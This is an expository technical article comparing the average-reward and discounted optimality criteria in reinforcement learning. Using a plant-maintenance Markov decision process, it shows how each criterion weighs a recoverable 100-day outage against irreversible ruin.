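# How average-reward and discounted criteria weigh a one-time catastrophic loss

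## The two criteria and the two kinds of loss

An optimality criterion is a rule for deciding which of two ways of acting is better when both produce rewards over time. Choosing a criterion takes some care when an agent acts without end, because each way of acting yields an infinite list of rewards that the criterion must turn into a single number. The two main criteria are the average-reward criterion, which scores the list by its long-run average per step, and the discounted criterion, which adds up the rewards but gives later ones less weight. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, describe the discounted criterion as the more popular one in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards, and note a growing interest in the average-reward criterion. The two criteria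 can treat one large loss very differently, depending largely on whether the agent can recover from it.

### Markov decision processes and policies

Researchers usually define both criteria for a Markov decision process (MDP). At each time step, the system is in some state and the agent picks one of the actions available there. The agent collects a numerical reward that depends on the state and action, and the system moves to a next state with fixed probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. The state must therefore include everything about the past that affects the future. For example, if a machine in the workshop will be back in three days, the state must record the three days left as well as the machine's location. The MDPs here have finitely many states and actions, and bounded rewards.

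An action in a Markov decision process (MDP) brings an immediate reward or loss and also changes what the agent can do next. Feinberg and Shwartz, in the *Introduction* to the *Handbook of Markov Decision Processes*, give this as the reason for having such models, since the decision with the largest immediate profit may be a poor one once its later effects are counted. They report that many experts regard Lloyd Shapley's work on stochastic games as the first study of MDPs, and they credit Richard Bellman with the systematic study of dynamic programming, which solves these problems by working back from later decisions to earlier ones.

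A policy is a rule for choosing actions. It may depend on the whole history so far, and it may randomise. A policy is stationary if its action probabilities depend only on the current state. For both criteria, a finite MDP always has an optimal policy that is stationary and does not randomise. Policies that depend on time still matter for analysing a mistake made exactly once, as the plant example will show.

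### Two ways to score an endless stream of rewards

The obvious way to score a policy is by its expected total reward, but when there is no last step, that total often has no finite value. A policy that earns 1 a day forever has an infinite total, as does one that earns 2 a day forever and one that earns 1 on every thousandth day and nothing in between. The second is clearly the best and the third the worst, but we can't rank them by their totals because, as Dewanto and Gallagher note, infinite values can't be compared with one another. Some reward streams don't even have an infinite total. If the rewards alternate between +1 and −1, the running sum alternates between 1 and 0 and never converges.

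One remedy is to divide by time. The gain of a policy π from a starting state s is its long-run average reward per step:

$$g(\pi,s)=\lim_{N\to\infty}\frac{1}{N}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{N-1} r_k \;\Big|\; s_0=s,\ \pi\right]$$

Here $r_k$ is the reward at step k, and 𝔼 is the expected value, the average over all the ways chance could turn out. The three policies above have gains of 1, 2 and 0.001. The gain as a criterion goes back to Howard's *Dynamic Programming and Markov Processes* (1960). For a stationary policy in a finite MDP, the limit always exists. If a policy keeps changing how actions are chosen, the running average can swing up and down forever. For that case, Wan, Yu and Sutton (2024), in *On Convergence of Average-Reward Q-Learning in Weakly Communicating Markov Decision Processes*, use the lower limit, the lowest level that the running average keeps coming back to. The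 best gain that any policy can achieve from s is g*(s), or g* if it is the same for every state.

The other remedy is to shrink later rewards until the sum converges. Fix a discount factor γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, and multiply a reward k steps away by γ to the power k:

$$V_\gamma(\pi,s)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k r_k \;\Big|\; s_0=s,\ \pi\right]$$

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 due in ten steps adds about 0.35 to the discounted sum. The weights 1, γ, γ², … add up to 1/(1−γ), so many authors multiply the sum by (1−γ). This gives the normalised discounted value, which is on the same scale as a single reward. For example, a constant stream of 1 has a normalised value of 1, whatever γ is.

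The standard reference for this treatment of discounting is Blackwell's *Discrete Dynamic Programming* (1962), in which the agent observes the system "say once a day" and a unit of income n days ahead is worth the nth power of the discount factor. Bellman had studied discounted sums in 1957, and Blackwell credits Howard with solving the problem earlier for a fixed discount factor. Blackwell was interested in the undiscounted case, which he approached by letting the discount factor rise towards 1.

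The meaning of the discount factor γ depends on the problem. Dewanto and Gallagher separate environments that have discounting built in from those where it is added for convenience. Built-in discounting may reflect an interest rate of (1−γ)/γ per step, or a constant probability of 1−γ per step that an outside event ends the process. Where neither applies, they treat γ as an artificial part of the solution method that keeps the sum finite. The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) instead classes the discount factor as part of the objective. The textbook's description is more useful for an account of large losses, because changing γ changes how much a distant loss counts, whatever the reason for choosing it.

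Dewanto and Gallagher point out that a constant γ, read as a chance of termination, may describe termination badly when that chance depends on the state or on what the agent does. A disaster that the agent can cause is one such case, so the model has to include it as a state that the agent can enter.

Lewis and Puterman observe in *Bias Optimality* that the gain concerns only long-run behaviour. Other, finer criteria, such as bias optimality and Blackwell optimality, supplement it.

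### Where an agent can return to, and where it cannot

Whether a loss can be recovered depends on how the states are connected. For example, a robot is in a building with two rooms, A and B, with an open door between them, and its policy is to walk to B and stay there. If the robot starts in A, it leaves and never returns, so A is a transient state under this policy, meaning that the agent visits it only finitely often. B is recurrent because once the robot reaches it, the robot is there infinitely often. These labels depend on the policy as well as the building, since both rooms would be recurrent if the robot patrolled back and forth instead.

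An MDP is communicating if the agent can get from every state to every other under some policy, as it can in the two rooms with the open door. The MDP stops being communicating if we add a loading ramp where the robot starts. The robot rolls into room A at the first step, whatever it does, and cannot get back up, so the ramp is transient under every policy. An MDP that has such transient states, but in which the agent can get between any two of the remaining states, in either direction, under some policy, is weakly communicating. Wan and colleagues trace communicating MDPs to Bather (1973) and weakly communicating MDPs to Platzman (1977). By their simple test, an MDP is communicating if and only if an agent that chooses at random, with some chance of taking every action in every state, keeps returning to every state.

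The final example replaces the ramp with a stairwell off room B. The robot can avoid the stairwell forever, but if it falls in, it stays at the bottom. This MDP is not even weakly communicating, because the rooms cannot be reached from the bottom of the stairs and are not transient under every policy, since a careful robot never leaves them.

Yu and Heidt (2026) draw the same practical line in *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs*. They write that mistakes in a weakly communicating MDP can always be undone, because a better policy can steer the process back out. In other MDPs, a policy may commit the agent irrevocably to worse long-run performance. Their examples are a robot that descends a slope too steep to climb again and one that damages its own parts on a risky route. Even when a mistake can be undone, the agent only regains the good states and what it used to earn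 there, not the rewards it missed on the way.

In every weakly communicating MDP, the best achievable gain is the same from all states, so a single number g* is enough. In other MDPs, g*(s) may differ between states, which lets us distinguish the two kinds of loss exactly. A loss is recoverable if the agent can afterwards earn the same long-run average reward as before. A trap is a state from which the best achievable gain is permanently lower, even if it doesn't fall to zero. The stairwell is a trap if the best average reward at the bottom is lower than in the rooms. If the two are equal, the fall is irreversible but the stairwell is not a trap.

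Whether an agent is trapped depends on the environment, not on its policy. A robot whose policy is to stay where it is may remain forever in the poorer of the two rooms, but it is not trapped, because the door is open and a different policy would take it to the better room.

Researchers use the word "catastrophe" in different senses. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, reserve it for irreparable errors, because a self-driving car cannot make up for a crash by driving superbly afterwards. In a broader sense, a catastrophe is any very large loss, recoverable or not. The broader sense is better for comparing the two criteria because it separates the size of a loss from its permanence.

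*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) gives a stricter formal definition of recovery. It compares an agent that follows the worst possible policy until some date, and then switches to the best one, with an agent that follows the best policy all along. The environment is recoverable if the gap between their expected values from that date on approaches zero as the date gets later. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that this means recovering from a mistake must lose less value as time goes by. This condition is hard to satisfy under a constant discount factor. A machine that is always out of action for 100 days after a mistake does not meet it, since the wait is as long in year fifty as in year one. The definition by gain is more lenient because it only requires that the agent can reach the old average again, however long that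 takes.

### The plant example

Two versions of a single example are enough to compare the criteria. An operator, the agent, runs a plant forever and each day either maintains it or skips maintenance. The reward is 1 on each day that the plant is working and the operator maintains it. Days are numbered from 0, and the operator makes one mistake, skipping maintenance only on day t.

In the recoverable version the mistake causes a 100-day outage. The 100 rewards from day t to day t+99 are 0, and from day t+100 the plant works again and pays 1 a day as before:

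$$r_k=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } t\le k\le t+99\\ 1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

In the ruin version the mistake destroys the plant, and every reward from day t onward is 0:

$$r_k=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } k<t\\ 0 & \text{if } k\ge t\end{cases}$$

As an MDP, the recoverable version has 100 states: one for the working plant, and 99 for the days of outage that remain after the day of the mistake, each marked with the number of days left. During the outage the operator can only wait. This MDP is communicating, because one skipped day leads from the working plant into the outage, and every outage state leads back to the working plant. The ruin version has two states, "working" and "destroyed", and no path from "destroyed" back to "working". The best achievable gain is 1 from "working" and 0 from "destroyed", so "destroyed" is a trap.

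*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) describes an example that closely resembles the ruin version. An agent receives a reward of 1 for as long as it takes one action. If it ever takes the other, it moves to a second state and receives 0 forever, whatever it does. Kosoy informally describes actions that enter traps as destroying value in the long run. The contrasting term, "nonfatal error", fits the 100-day outage.

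Skipping maintenance saves the operator nothing in this set-up, so no rational operator would skip it. The example shows how much weight each criterion gives the mistake. Once skipping saves even a little, that weight determines whether an optimal operator will skip.

### What can vary in a loss

When people call a disaster "catastrophic", they tend to conflate several of its features. With the plant, we can easily vary these features one at a time.

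The size of a loss is the total reward lost, which is 100 for the outage. Losses of the same size can differ in duration. A fine of 100 on a single day costs as much in total as 100 days without income. In the ruin version, the loss is never more than 1 on any single day, but it lasts forever, so the undiscounted total is infinite. The date of the loss is t in the formulas. The operator may skip on day 0 or on day 10,000, and the outage is otherwise the same.

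In the basic example, a skipped day always leads to the outage. In a sturdier plant, a skipped day might lead to an outage only one time in 1,000. Both criteria are expected values, so they weight each outcome by its probability and add no extra penalty for risk.

Unlike the other features, recurrence depends on the policy as well as the plant. After an outage the plant works again, and the operator can repeat the mistake. Under a stationary policy, the operator cannot make it exactly once. An operator who skips whenever the plant is working will skip again on the first day after every outage, and one who skips with some fixed small probability each day will cause infinitely many outages over an endless future. Making the mistake exactly once in the recoverable version therefore requires either a policy that depends on the date or additional states that record whether the mistake has already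 occurred. Ruin can happen at most once under any policy, because it destroys the plant.

Two questions follow. First, what does each criterion make an optimal agent do about these kinds of loss when avoiding them means giving up other reward? Second, how large does the outage or the ruin appear when regret is the measure of the agent's performance? Regret is the reward an agent forgoes compared with a stated benchmark, usually the best policy for the true environment.

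## Why a finite loss leaves the long-run average unchanged

A loss with a finite total subtracts a fixed amount from the sum of the rewards, while the number of steps we divide by to get the gain keeps growing. Its effect on the average therefore shrinks to zero, however large the loss. The proof takes a few lines and needs only two lists of rewards, not a Markov decision process.

### The proof

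Let $r_0, r_1, \dots$ be the rewards from one way of acting and $r'_0, r'_1, \dots$ the rewards from another. If chance plays a part, these are expected rewards. Suppose that the running totals of the two lists never differ by more than some number L:

$$\left|\sum_{k=0}^{n-1} r_k-\sum_{k=0}^{n-1} r'_k\right|\le L\qquad\text{for every } n$$

Write $A_n$ and $A'_n$ for the two averages over the first n steps. Dividing by n gives

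$$|A_n-A'_n|\le \frac{L}{n}$$

Since L is fixed, L/n tends to zero as n grows. If $A_n$ converges, then $A'_n$ converges to the same number, and the two gains are equal. If $A_n$ oscillates forever, $A'_n$ eventually oscillates between the same levels, so the lower limits are equal too. A larger L makes the gap between the averages take longer to shrink, but does not change their long-run values.

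For the 100-day outage, L is 100. An operator who always maintains the plant has an average of 1. If the operator skips maintenance on day t, the average over the first n days is 1 − 100/n once the outage is over, whatever the value of t. That is 0.9 after 1,000 days, 0.99 after 10,000 and 0.9999 after a million. With a 100-year outage, the average takes about 3.65 million days to get back to 0.99, but it still tends to 1.

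Researchers who study games on graphs call this property prefix-independence. An objective is prefix-independent if adding or removing a finite opening stretch never changes its value. *Expectation in Stochastic Games with Prefix-independent Objectives* (2024) lists the mean payoff, another name for the long-run average, as prefix-independent, but not the total payoff. *The Weak Negotiation Function* (2026) gives an example in which two players each receive 1 per step for staying at one point of a graph and 0 per step for staying at either of two others. Both players have a payoff of 1 if they reach the first point and 0 if they don't, whatever they gain or lose on the way. The proof above covers a little more than prefix-independence, because it allows the two lists to differ on infinitely many steps as long as their running totals stay within L of each other.

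### Rewards forgone at the start

Lewis and Puterman give a two-state example. In the starting state, the agent can choose an action with a reward of 100 or one with a reward of 1. Both lead to the other state, which gives a reward of 1 per step forever. The totals differ by 99, so the averages over n steps differ by 99/n, which shrinks to zero as n grows. Both choices therefore have a gain, or long-run average reward, of 1. An agent that maximises only the gain has no reason to prefer the reward of 100, although Lewis and Puterman remark that any rational decision-maker would take it.

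Increasing the forgone reward doesn't change the long-run average, as long as the reward is finite. In an example from Jonsson's *An Axiomatic Approach to Markov Decision Problems* (2017), the agent's first action gives a reward of either 2 or c, and from then on the rewards alternate between 0 and 2 whatever the agent does. The gain is 1 either way, so taking the 2 is gain-optimal even if c is a billion. According to Jonsson, the standard criticism of the average-reward criterion is that it ignores improvements in any finite number of periods. The criterion also violates the first of his axioms for rational preferences, which requires an agent to prefer a stream that is higher in one period and no lower in any other.

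Lewis and Puterman's other example is closer to practice. A warehouse manager follows the rule "when stock falls below s, order enough to bring it up to S", with s and S chosen to minimise the long-run average cost. The manager could order in any way for any finite time, even leaving the shelves empty for a year, then switch to this rule and still achieve the optimal average cost. To choose among policies that tie in this way, Lewis and Puterman use the bias, the expected total by which rewards exceed or fall short of the gain.

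Ties in gain are common in problems where the agent has to reach a goal and then stays there. Mahadevan (1996), in *An Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Computing Bias-Optimal Policies*, points out that the gain is the same whether the agent loses a little reward or a lot on the way to the goal. In an environment from *A nearly Blackwell-optimal policy gradient method* (2021), every stationary policy has a gain of −1, so all are gain-optimal, even though they earn different rewards before reaching their long-run behavior.

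### Outages of random length

The outage in the plant example always lasts 100 days, but most repairs take an uncertain time. Suppose that the outage starts on day 0 and lasts T days, where T is random but finite with certainty, meaning that an outage that never ends has probability zero. On day k the plant is still out of action with probability P(T > k), so the expected loss per day over the first n days is

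$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}P(T>k)$$

This is the average of the first n of these probabilities. Because T is finite with certainty, P(T > k) falls to zero as k grows, and if the terms of a sequence tend to zero, so does their average. The gain is therefore still 1. Starting the outage on a later day can only reduce the loss within the first n days.

If the expected duration is finite, the sum never exceeds it, and the earlier proof applies with L equal to the expected duration. The argument also works when the expected duration is infinite. Suppose the probability of an outage longer than n days is about 1/√n, so that one outage in 100 lasts more than 10,000 days and one in 1,000 lasts more than a million. The expected number of days lost in the first n days is then about 2√n. This grows without limit, which is why the expected duration is infinite, but it grows more slowly than n. The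 expected loss per day is about 2/√n, which is 2% over the first 10,000 days, 0.2% over the first million and 0.02% over the first 100 million.

Under a stationary policy in a finite MDP, an outage that is sure to end has a finite expected length. From each of its finitely many states there is some chance of getting out within a fixed number of steps, so the probability that it is still going falls geometrically. Under a policy that changes with time, an outage can be sure to end but have an infinite expected length. Suppose the operator has to order the restart and, if the plant is idle on the kth day of the outage, does so with probability 1/(2k). The chance that the plant is still idle after n days is then roughly 0.56/√n. The expected number of days of lost income is infinite, but the policy is still gain-optimal.

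### Outages that keep coming back

The proof assumed a fixed limit L on the total loss, but the long-run average stays the same as long as the loss over the first n days grows more slowly than n. Suppose the operator skips maintenance on days 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and so on, doubling the date each time. The outages never stop, and the total loss is infinite. But only 10 of them start in the first million days, costing 1,000 days of income, or 0.1% of the reward. In the first billion days there are 20, which cost 0.0002%. The share lost keeps shrinking toward zero, so the gain is still 1.

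If the operator instead causes an outage every 10,000 days, each cycle has 9,900 working days and 100 idle ones, and the gain falls to 0.99. Each outage is as long as before and the plant always recovers, but the gain falls because outages now take up a fixed share of the time. An operator who skips at random, with a 1 in 10,000 chance each working day, has a gain of about 0.9901.

*General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) proves a rule for all such streams of ones and zeros. The rule pairs each run of ones with the run of zeros that follows it and uses the share of ones in each pair. If these shares approach a limit, that limit is the lowest level to which the running average keeps returning. Pairing each run of ones with the zeros before it gives the highest level in the same way, and if the two levels are equal, the average converges. With outages on the doubling dates,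 the working runs keep getting longer while the outages stay at 100 days, so both levels are 1. With an outage every 10,000 days, both are 0.99.

The average may not converge if the outages lengthen as fast as the gaps between them. In one of Hutter's examples, the agent earns 1 for one step, 0 for two, 1 for four, 0 for eight and so on, and its running average keeps swinging between about one third and two thirds. If the agent could have earned 1 at every step, these outages reduce the lower limit of its average from 1 to 1/3.

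Between these cases, losses can be very heavy and still leave the gain unchanged. Wang and Si (2026), in *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs*, use an MDP with a single state and two actions, a good one with reward 1 and a bad one with reward 0. They choose checkpoints, each at least twice as late as the one before, and construct a policy that has taken the bad action on a fraction 1/n of all steps by the nth checkpoint. If the checkpoints fall on steps 1, 2, 4 and so on, the agent has taken the bad action 49,932 times by step 1,048,576, and it takes it another 45,393 times in a row just before the next checkpoint. At one step a day, that is 124 years without reward. These stretches keep getting longer, but 1/n tends to zero, so the policy is gain-optimal. Wang and Si show that for any function that grows more slowly than time, such as the square root of the number of steps, they can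 space the checkpoints so that the loss outgrows every multiple of it.

### Chances of ruin

Ruin differs from these outages because the loss never ends, so no finite L can bound it. In the ruin version of the plant, the expected reward on day k is the probability that the plant is still working that day. This probability never increases over time, and it approaches the probability that the plant is never destroyed. The averages approach the same limit, so a policy's gain in this example is the probability that the plant is never destroyed.

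If the operator takes a single 0.001 risk of ruin, the gain is 0.999, whether the risk comes on day 0 or day 10 million. This is an average across possible histories. The long-run average is 1 in 999 out of 1,000 histories and 0 in the other, even if the plant worked for 10 million days before it was destroyed. If the destroyed plant still earned 0.4 a day as a scrapyard, the same risk would lower the gain only to 0.9994. Judged by the gain alone, even a one-in-a-billion chance of ruin is worse than a guaranteed million-day outage.

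In an example from Wang and Si, the agent's first action determines all its later rewards. One of two actions leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, the other leads to a state that gives 0 forever, and the agent doesn't know which is which. An agent that picks the right action with probability one half has a gain of one half.

If the operator runs the same risk every day, however, the gain is 0. With a daily chance of ruin of 0.001, the probability that the plant is still working falls by 0.1% a day and tends to zero. The operator can expect to collect 999 days of income, and a finite total averages 0 over an endless future. A smaller constant risk gives the same result. *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (Reinhardt, Anand and colleagues, 2024) describes a process with a constant chance of ending each hour and a 70% chance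 of lasting 20 years. It survives each hour with a probability of about 0.999998, so its expected life is about 56 years. If the plant had this risk of ruin, its gain would be 0, the same as if the operator had destroyed it on the first day.

The gain is positive only if the risk falls fast enough for the plant to have some chance of lasting forever. If the chance of ruin is 0.001 on day 0 and halves every day, the daily chances add up to 0.002, and the gain is about 0.998.

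### Which gain-optimal policies contain a disaster

A stationary policy always acts the same way in the same state, which limits where it can cause a disaster without lowering the gain. In a finite MDP, an agent following such a policy spends a fixed share of its time, on average, in each recurrent state it settles into. If the policy causes a disaster in one of these states, the disaster recurs at a steady rate, like the outage every 10,000 days, and lowers the gain unless the action that causes it brings in enough reward to compensate. In the plant example, the stationary policy of skipping maintenance whenever the plant works has a gain of 0 because each outage leads straight into the next.

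The exception is a disaster in a transient state, which the agent leaves for good. Suppose the plant begins in a commissioning state that it never returns to, and skipping a test there causes the 100-day outage. A stationary policy that skips the test and then maintains the plant every day is still gain-optimal. Lewis and Puterman's choice between 100 and 1 has the same form, since the agent never returns to the starting state.

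Which states an agent leaves for good can depend on its policy. Suppose the operator could choose between a repair that takes 100 days and one that takes 10,000. A stationary policy that always maintains the plant but chooses the slow repair during an outage is still gain-optimal. If the plant is broken at the start, the operator wastes 9,900 days, but no further outage follows. By contrast, Dewanto and Gallagher define a recurrent MDP as one in which every state is recurrent under every stationary policy. In such an MDP, a stationary policy that makes a mistake in any state will keep repeating it, which lowers the long-run average.

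Skipping a single day in the plant example requires either a policy that depends on the date or extra states. If the extra states count the days up to t, the agent leaves them for good, so they are transient like the commissioning state. No finite number of extra states would be enough for the outages on the doubling dates. Jonsson uses a standard result that explains why. The expected rewards under a stationary policy are the sum of a repeating pattern and a remainder with a finite total. The repeating pattern determines the gain, so any loss that leaves the gain unchanged must be in the remainder and have a finite total. Only a policy that depends on time or on the past can have an infinite total loss and still be gain-optimal.

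### Bounded rewards and an endless future

The proof for outages of random length relies on bounded rewards. The plant can lose at most 1 a day, so a loss of a million takes at least a million days, and most of a very long outage lies beyond any given day n. The proof fails if the whole loss can fall on one day. Suppose an accident on day 0 brings a fine of 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on. The fine is finite with certainty, and in every history the average recovers to 1. But the expected fine is infinite, so the expected average over the first n days is minus infinity for every n, and the gain is therefore minus infinity too.

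Rare losses also affect the long-run average if they can grow without limit. For example, a plant that otherwise earns 1 a day might be fined 1,000 on day 1,000, 2,000 on day 2,000, 4,000 on day 4,000 and so on. It would receive only 10 fines in the first million days, but its average would end up swinging between about −1 and 0. Reinhardt and colleagues describe a more extreme case, in which designers who need a system to stay within strict safety limits assign an infinite loss to any breach. One breach would then make every later average infinitely bad.

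The result also assumes that the plant never closes. If it closes after 1,000 days, one outage lowers the average reward by 10%, and if it closes after 20 years, by about 1.4%. The reduction shrinks as the plant's life gets longer, but reaches zero only in the limit. Hutter shows that taking this limit can lead to a policy that collects nothing. In his example, an agent can collect only one reward in its life, worth (k−1)/k if it acts at step k, so it gains a little by waiting. An agent with a life of m steps should therefore wait until step m to act. As m grows, so does the wait, and in the limit the agent never acts. That policy is still gain-optimal, because a single reward adds nothing to an average over infinitely many steps.

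## How discounting weighs a loss by its date and length

The discounted criterion counts every loss because it adds up rewards without dividing by the number of steps. Missing a reward of 1 on day k lowers the sum by γ^k, however many days follow. We add up these daily amounts to get the total loss from an outage or from ruin.

### The weight of a loss

Suppose the plant loses 1 a day for d days, starting on day t. The weights of the lost days form a geometric series:

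$$\sum_{k=t}^{t+d-1}\gamma^k=\frac{\gamma^t}{1-\gamma}-\frac{\gamma^{t+d}}{1-\gamma}=\gamma^t\,\frac{1-\gamma^d}{1-\gamma}$$

The middle expression is the cost of ruin on day t minus the cost of ruin on day t+d. An outage costs less than ruin because the plant earns again from day t+d.

In the last expression, γ^t depends only on the date, so each day of delay shrinks the weight of the whole loss by the same proportion. The factor 1/(1−γ) is the value on day 0 of an income of 1 a day forever, and 1−γ^d is the share of that value that falls in the first d days. Under ruin the loss never ends, so γ^d goes to 0 and the share becomes 1. The weight of ruin is therefore γ^t/(1−γ), which is still finite and shrinks with delay just as the weight of an outage does.

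At γ = 0.99, the loss from an outage on day 0 is 63.4 out of a possible 100, and the loss from ruin is the full 100. On day 500, the losses are 0.42 and 0.66, both smaller than the loss of a single day's income on day 0. As an outage gets longer, its loss quickly approaches that of ruin. If the plant stops on day 0 for 1,000 days, the loss is 99.996, even though the plant then runs forever.

### When an outage counts for less than ruin

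The outage and the ruin share the factor γ^t, so if they start on the same day, the ratio of their weights is 1−γ^100, whatever that day is. It depends heavily on the discount factor:

| Discount factor γ | 1/(1−γ), in days | Cost of a 100-day outage on day 0 | Cost of ruin on day 0 | Ratio of outage to ruin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 | 63.4 | 100 | 0.634 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 95.2 | 1,000 | 0.095 |
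| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 99.5 | 10,000 | 0.010 |

As γ approaches 1, the discounted loss from the outage approaches 100, its undiscounted size, while the discounted loss from ruin grows without limit. The ratio of the outage loss to the ruin loss therefore goes to 0. Some of the finer criteria also let γ approach 1.

Discounting therefore weighs a permanent loss much more heavily than a recoverable one only when the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), is long compared with the recovery time. For ruin to weigh ten times as much as the 100-day outage, the horizon has to be about 950 days. A discount factor of 0.999 is enough for that, but if the repair took ten years, the outage would weigh 97% as much as ruin.

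Hutter measures the effective horizon by the number of steps after which half of the weight remains. For a constant γ, this is ln 2/ln(1/γ). An outage of this length loses half as much discounted reward as ruin does. The length is 69 days at γ = 0.99 and 693 days at γ = 0.999.

### Ruin at a distance

An agent that maximises the long-run average ignores a recoverable loss of any size. Discounting has the opposite fault: the agent will accept a permanent loss for almost nothing if the loss is far enough away. Suppose someone offers the operator 1 unit now in exchange for the ruin of the plant k days later. The operator accepts if the unit is worth more than the ruin costs:

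$$1>\frac{\gamma^k}{1-\gamma}\qquad\text{or}\qquad k>\frac{\ln(1-\gamma)}{\ln\gamma}$$

The operator accepts when k is at least 459 at γ = 0.99, 6,905 (about 19 years) at γ = 0.999, and 92,099 (about 252 years) at γ = 0.9999. An operator who maximises the gain refuses at every k, because ruin lowers the gain from 1 to 0 and a single unit adds nothing to it.

If the loss is a 100-day outage instead of ruin, the discounting operator accepts from k = 413 at γ = 0.99, only 46 days earlier than for ruin. This operator would therefore rather lose the plant forever 46 days from now than have the outage start today.

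Because the weight of a loss falls exponentially with delay, the delay at which the operator accepts the loss grows only with the logarithm of its size. If the plant earned a million a day instead of 1, the operator would still give it up for 1 unit at γ = 0.99, provided the ruin was at least 1,833 days away. That is less than four years longer than the delay required when the plant earns 1 a day.

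A different calculation, by Dewanto and Gallagher, gives the same threshold. They ask how many steps τ an agent must look ahead to compute the discounted sum to within a given error, and they bound the neglected rewards by γ^τ/(1−γ) when no reward exceeds 1. This bound is exactly the weight of ruin from day τ. With an allowed error of 1 and γ = 0.99, τ is 459 days. A planner who looked no further ahead would compute the sum to within one day's income but would miss the destruction of the plant if it were due the next day.

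### The discount factor as a chance of survival

Whether this trade is a mistake for the operator depends on where the discount factor comes from. If the plant has a constant chance of 1−γ of closing after each day, for reasons outside the operator's control, it is still open on day k with probability γ^k. The discounted sum is then the expected total reward the operator collects, with no preference for early rewards. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives this justification using an agent that may die at each step and does not care what happens after its death.

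On this reading, the factor γ^t in the weight formula is the chance that the plant lasts until day t, and (1−γ^d)/(1−γ) is the expected number of days it will be open over the following d days if it does. At γ = 0.99, the plant has a 0.66% chance of reaching day 500 and would have an expected 100 days left if it did. Ruin on day 500 therefore destroys an expected 0.66 days of income, and giving up that income for 1 unit is a good bargain.

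Whether the bargain is a good one depends on the assumed risk of closure. A daily survival chance of 0.99 gives the plant a 2.6% chance of lasting a year, which is far too pessimistic for most plants. The process that Reinhardt and colleagues describe has a 70% chance of lasting 20 years, or a daily survival chance of about 0.99995. At that rate, the 100-day outage weighs about 0.5% as much as ruin, and the operator should refuse 1 unit in exchange for any ruin less than about 550 years away. If an engineer chose 0.99 to make a calculation converge faster, the plant's prospects don't justify the operator's indifference to day 500.

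The justification also requires that nothing after the closure matters. If the plant's destruction poisons a river, the harm goes on whether or not the plant would have closed in the meantime, so the plant's life expectancy is no reason to discount it.

A constant γ also cannot represent a risk of ending that depends on the agent's actions. Suppose a maintained plant never breaks down, while a neglected one has a 1% chance each day of breaking down for good. An analyst who has only seen neglected plants might set γ to 0.99 and leave the breakdown out of the model. In that model the plant fails at the same rate whatever the operator does, so an optimal operator skips maintenance if it costs anything.

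Some recent methods let the discount factor depend on what the agent does. *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator* (2022) adds the accumulated cost of the agent's past actions to the state, and uses the chance of continuing at that cost as the discount factor. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives each action in each state a survival chance α, multiplies the reward by α and replaces γ with γα. Suppose the reward is 1 per day, γ is 0.999 for outside risks, and α is 1 with maintenance and 0.99 without. Constant maintenance is then worth 1,000 and constant neglect about 90, so neglect would need to earn the operator more than eleven times as much per day to be the better choice.

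The zero point of the reward scale also matters when survival depends on the agent. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) points out that ceasing to exist is equivalent, for an agent that maximises value, to entering a state with reward 0 forever. Adding a positive constant to every reward raises the value of all policies equally if only outside events can end the process, but if the agent's actions can end it, the constant adds more value to policies under which the agent survives longer. When rewards are negative, ruin can count as a gain. For example, if the plant lost 1 a day while it ran and the operator could not switch it off, ruin on day 0 would be a gain of 100 at γ = 0.99.

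Lattimore and Hutter discuss the alternative of using no discount function and describing every such risk within the environment. They call this elegant, but the designer can no longer directly control how short-sighted the agent is, and the total reward must still be finite.

### Why the agent keeps to its plan

Ruin on day 500 is a loss of 0.66 when valued on day 0 and 100 when valued on day 500. With a constant discount factor, this increase does not make an operator who accepted the ruin in exchange for 1 unit disagree with that decision later. As the date approaches, the weight of the ruin rises by a factor of 1/γ a day, and so does the weight of every other future reward. The ratio between any two of them stays the same, and so does the operator's ranking of the options that remain.

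For example, suppose the operator has accepted the unit and will have a chance to cancel the ruin on day 499. The ruin is then one day away and weighs 99, so the operator will give up any amount below 99 to cancel it. On day 0, a loss of 99 on day 499 weighs 0.66, the same as the ruin. The operator who accepts the deal therefore already intends to give up as much as 99 to cancel the ruin, and does so when the time comes. Following the original plan consistently does not make it prudent. If there is no chance to cancel, the operator loses the plant for the sake of one unit received 500 days earlier.

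Under discount functions other than the exponential, the ratio between the weights of two future rewards depends on the date on which they are compared. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) notes this for hyperbolic discounting, which gives a reward n days away a weight of 1/(1+κn), where κ sets how quickly the weight falls. Suppose maintenance on day 30 costs 10 and prevents a loss of 15 on day 40, and κ is 1. On day 0 the discounted cost is 0.32 and the discounted loss is 0.37, so the operator plans to do the maintenance. On day 30 the cost is 10 and the discounted loss is only 1.36, so the operator skips it. Under exponential discounting with γ = 0.99, the loss outweighs the cost on both days.

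Lattimore and Hutter prove exactly when an agent avoids such reversals. They let the agent use a different list of weights at each time k. The agent is consistent in every environment if and only if its weights for the future at time k are a constant multiple of the weights it gave those same dates at the start. Such an agent is consistent because multiplying all the weights by the same positive number cannot change which policy is best. If the ratio between the weights of two dates changed, the agent could face a choice between rewards on those dates about which it would change its mind.

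Discounting is usually "sliding", meaning that a reward's weight depends only on how far in the future it is. Under the theorem, each extra day of delay must then multiply the weight by the same constant γ. Lattimore and Hutter credit this result to Strotz (1955).

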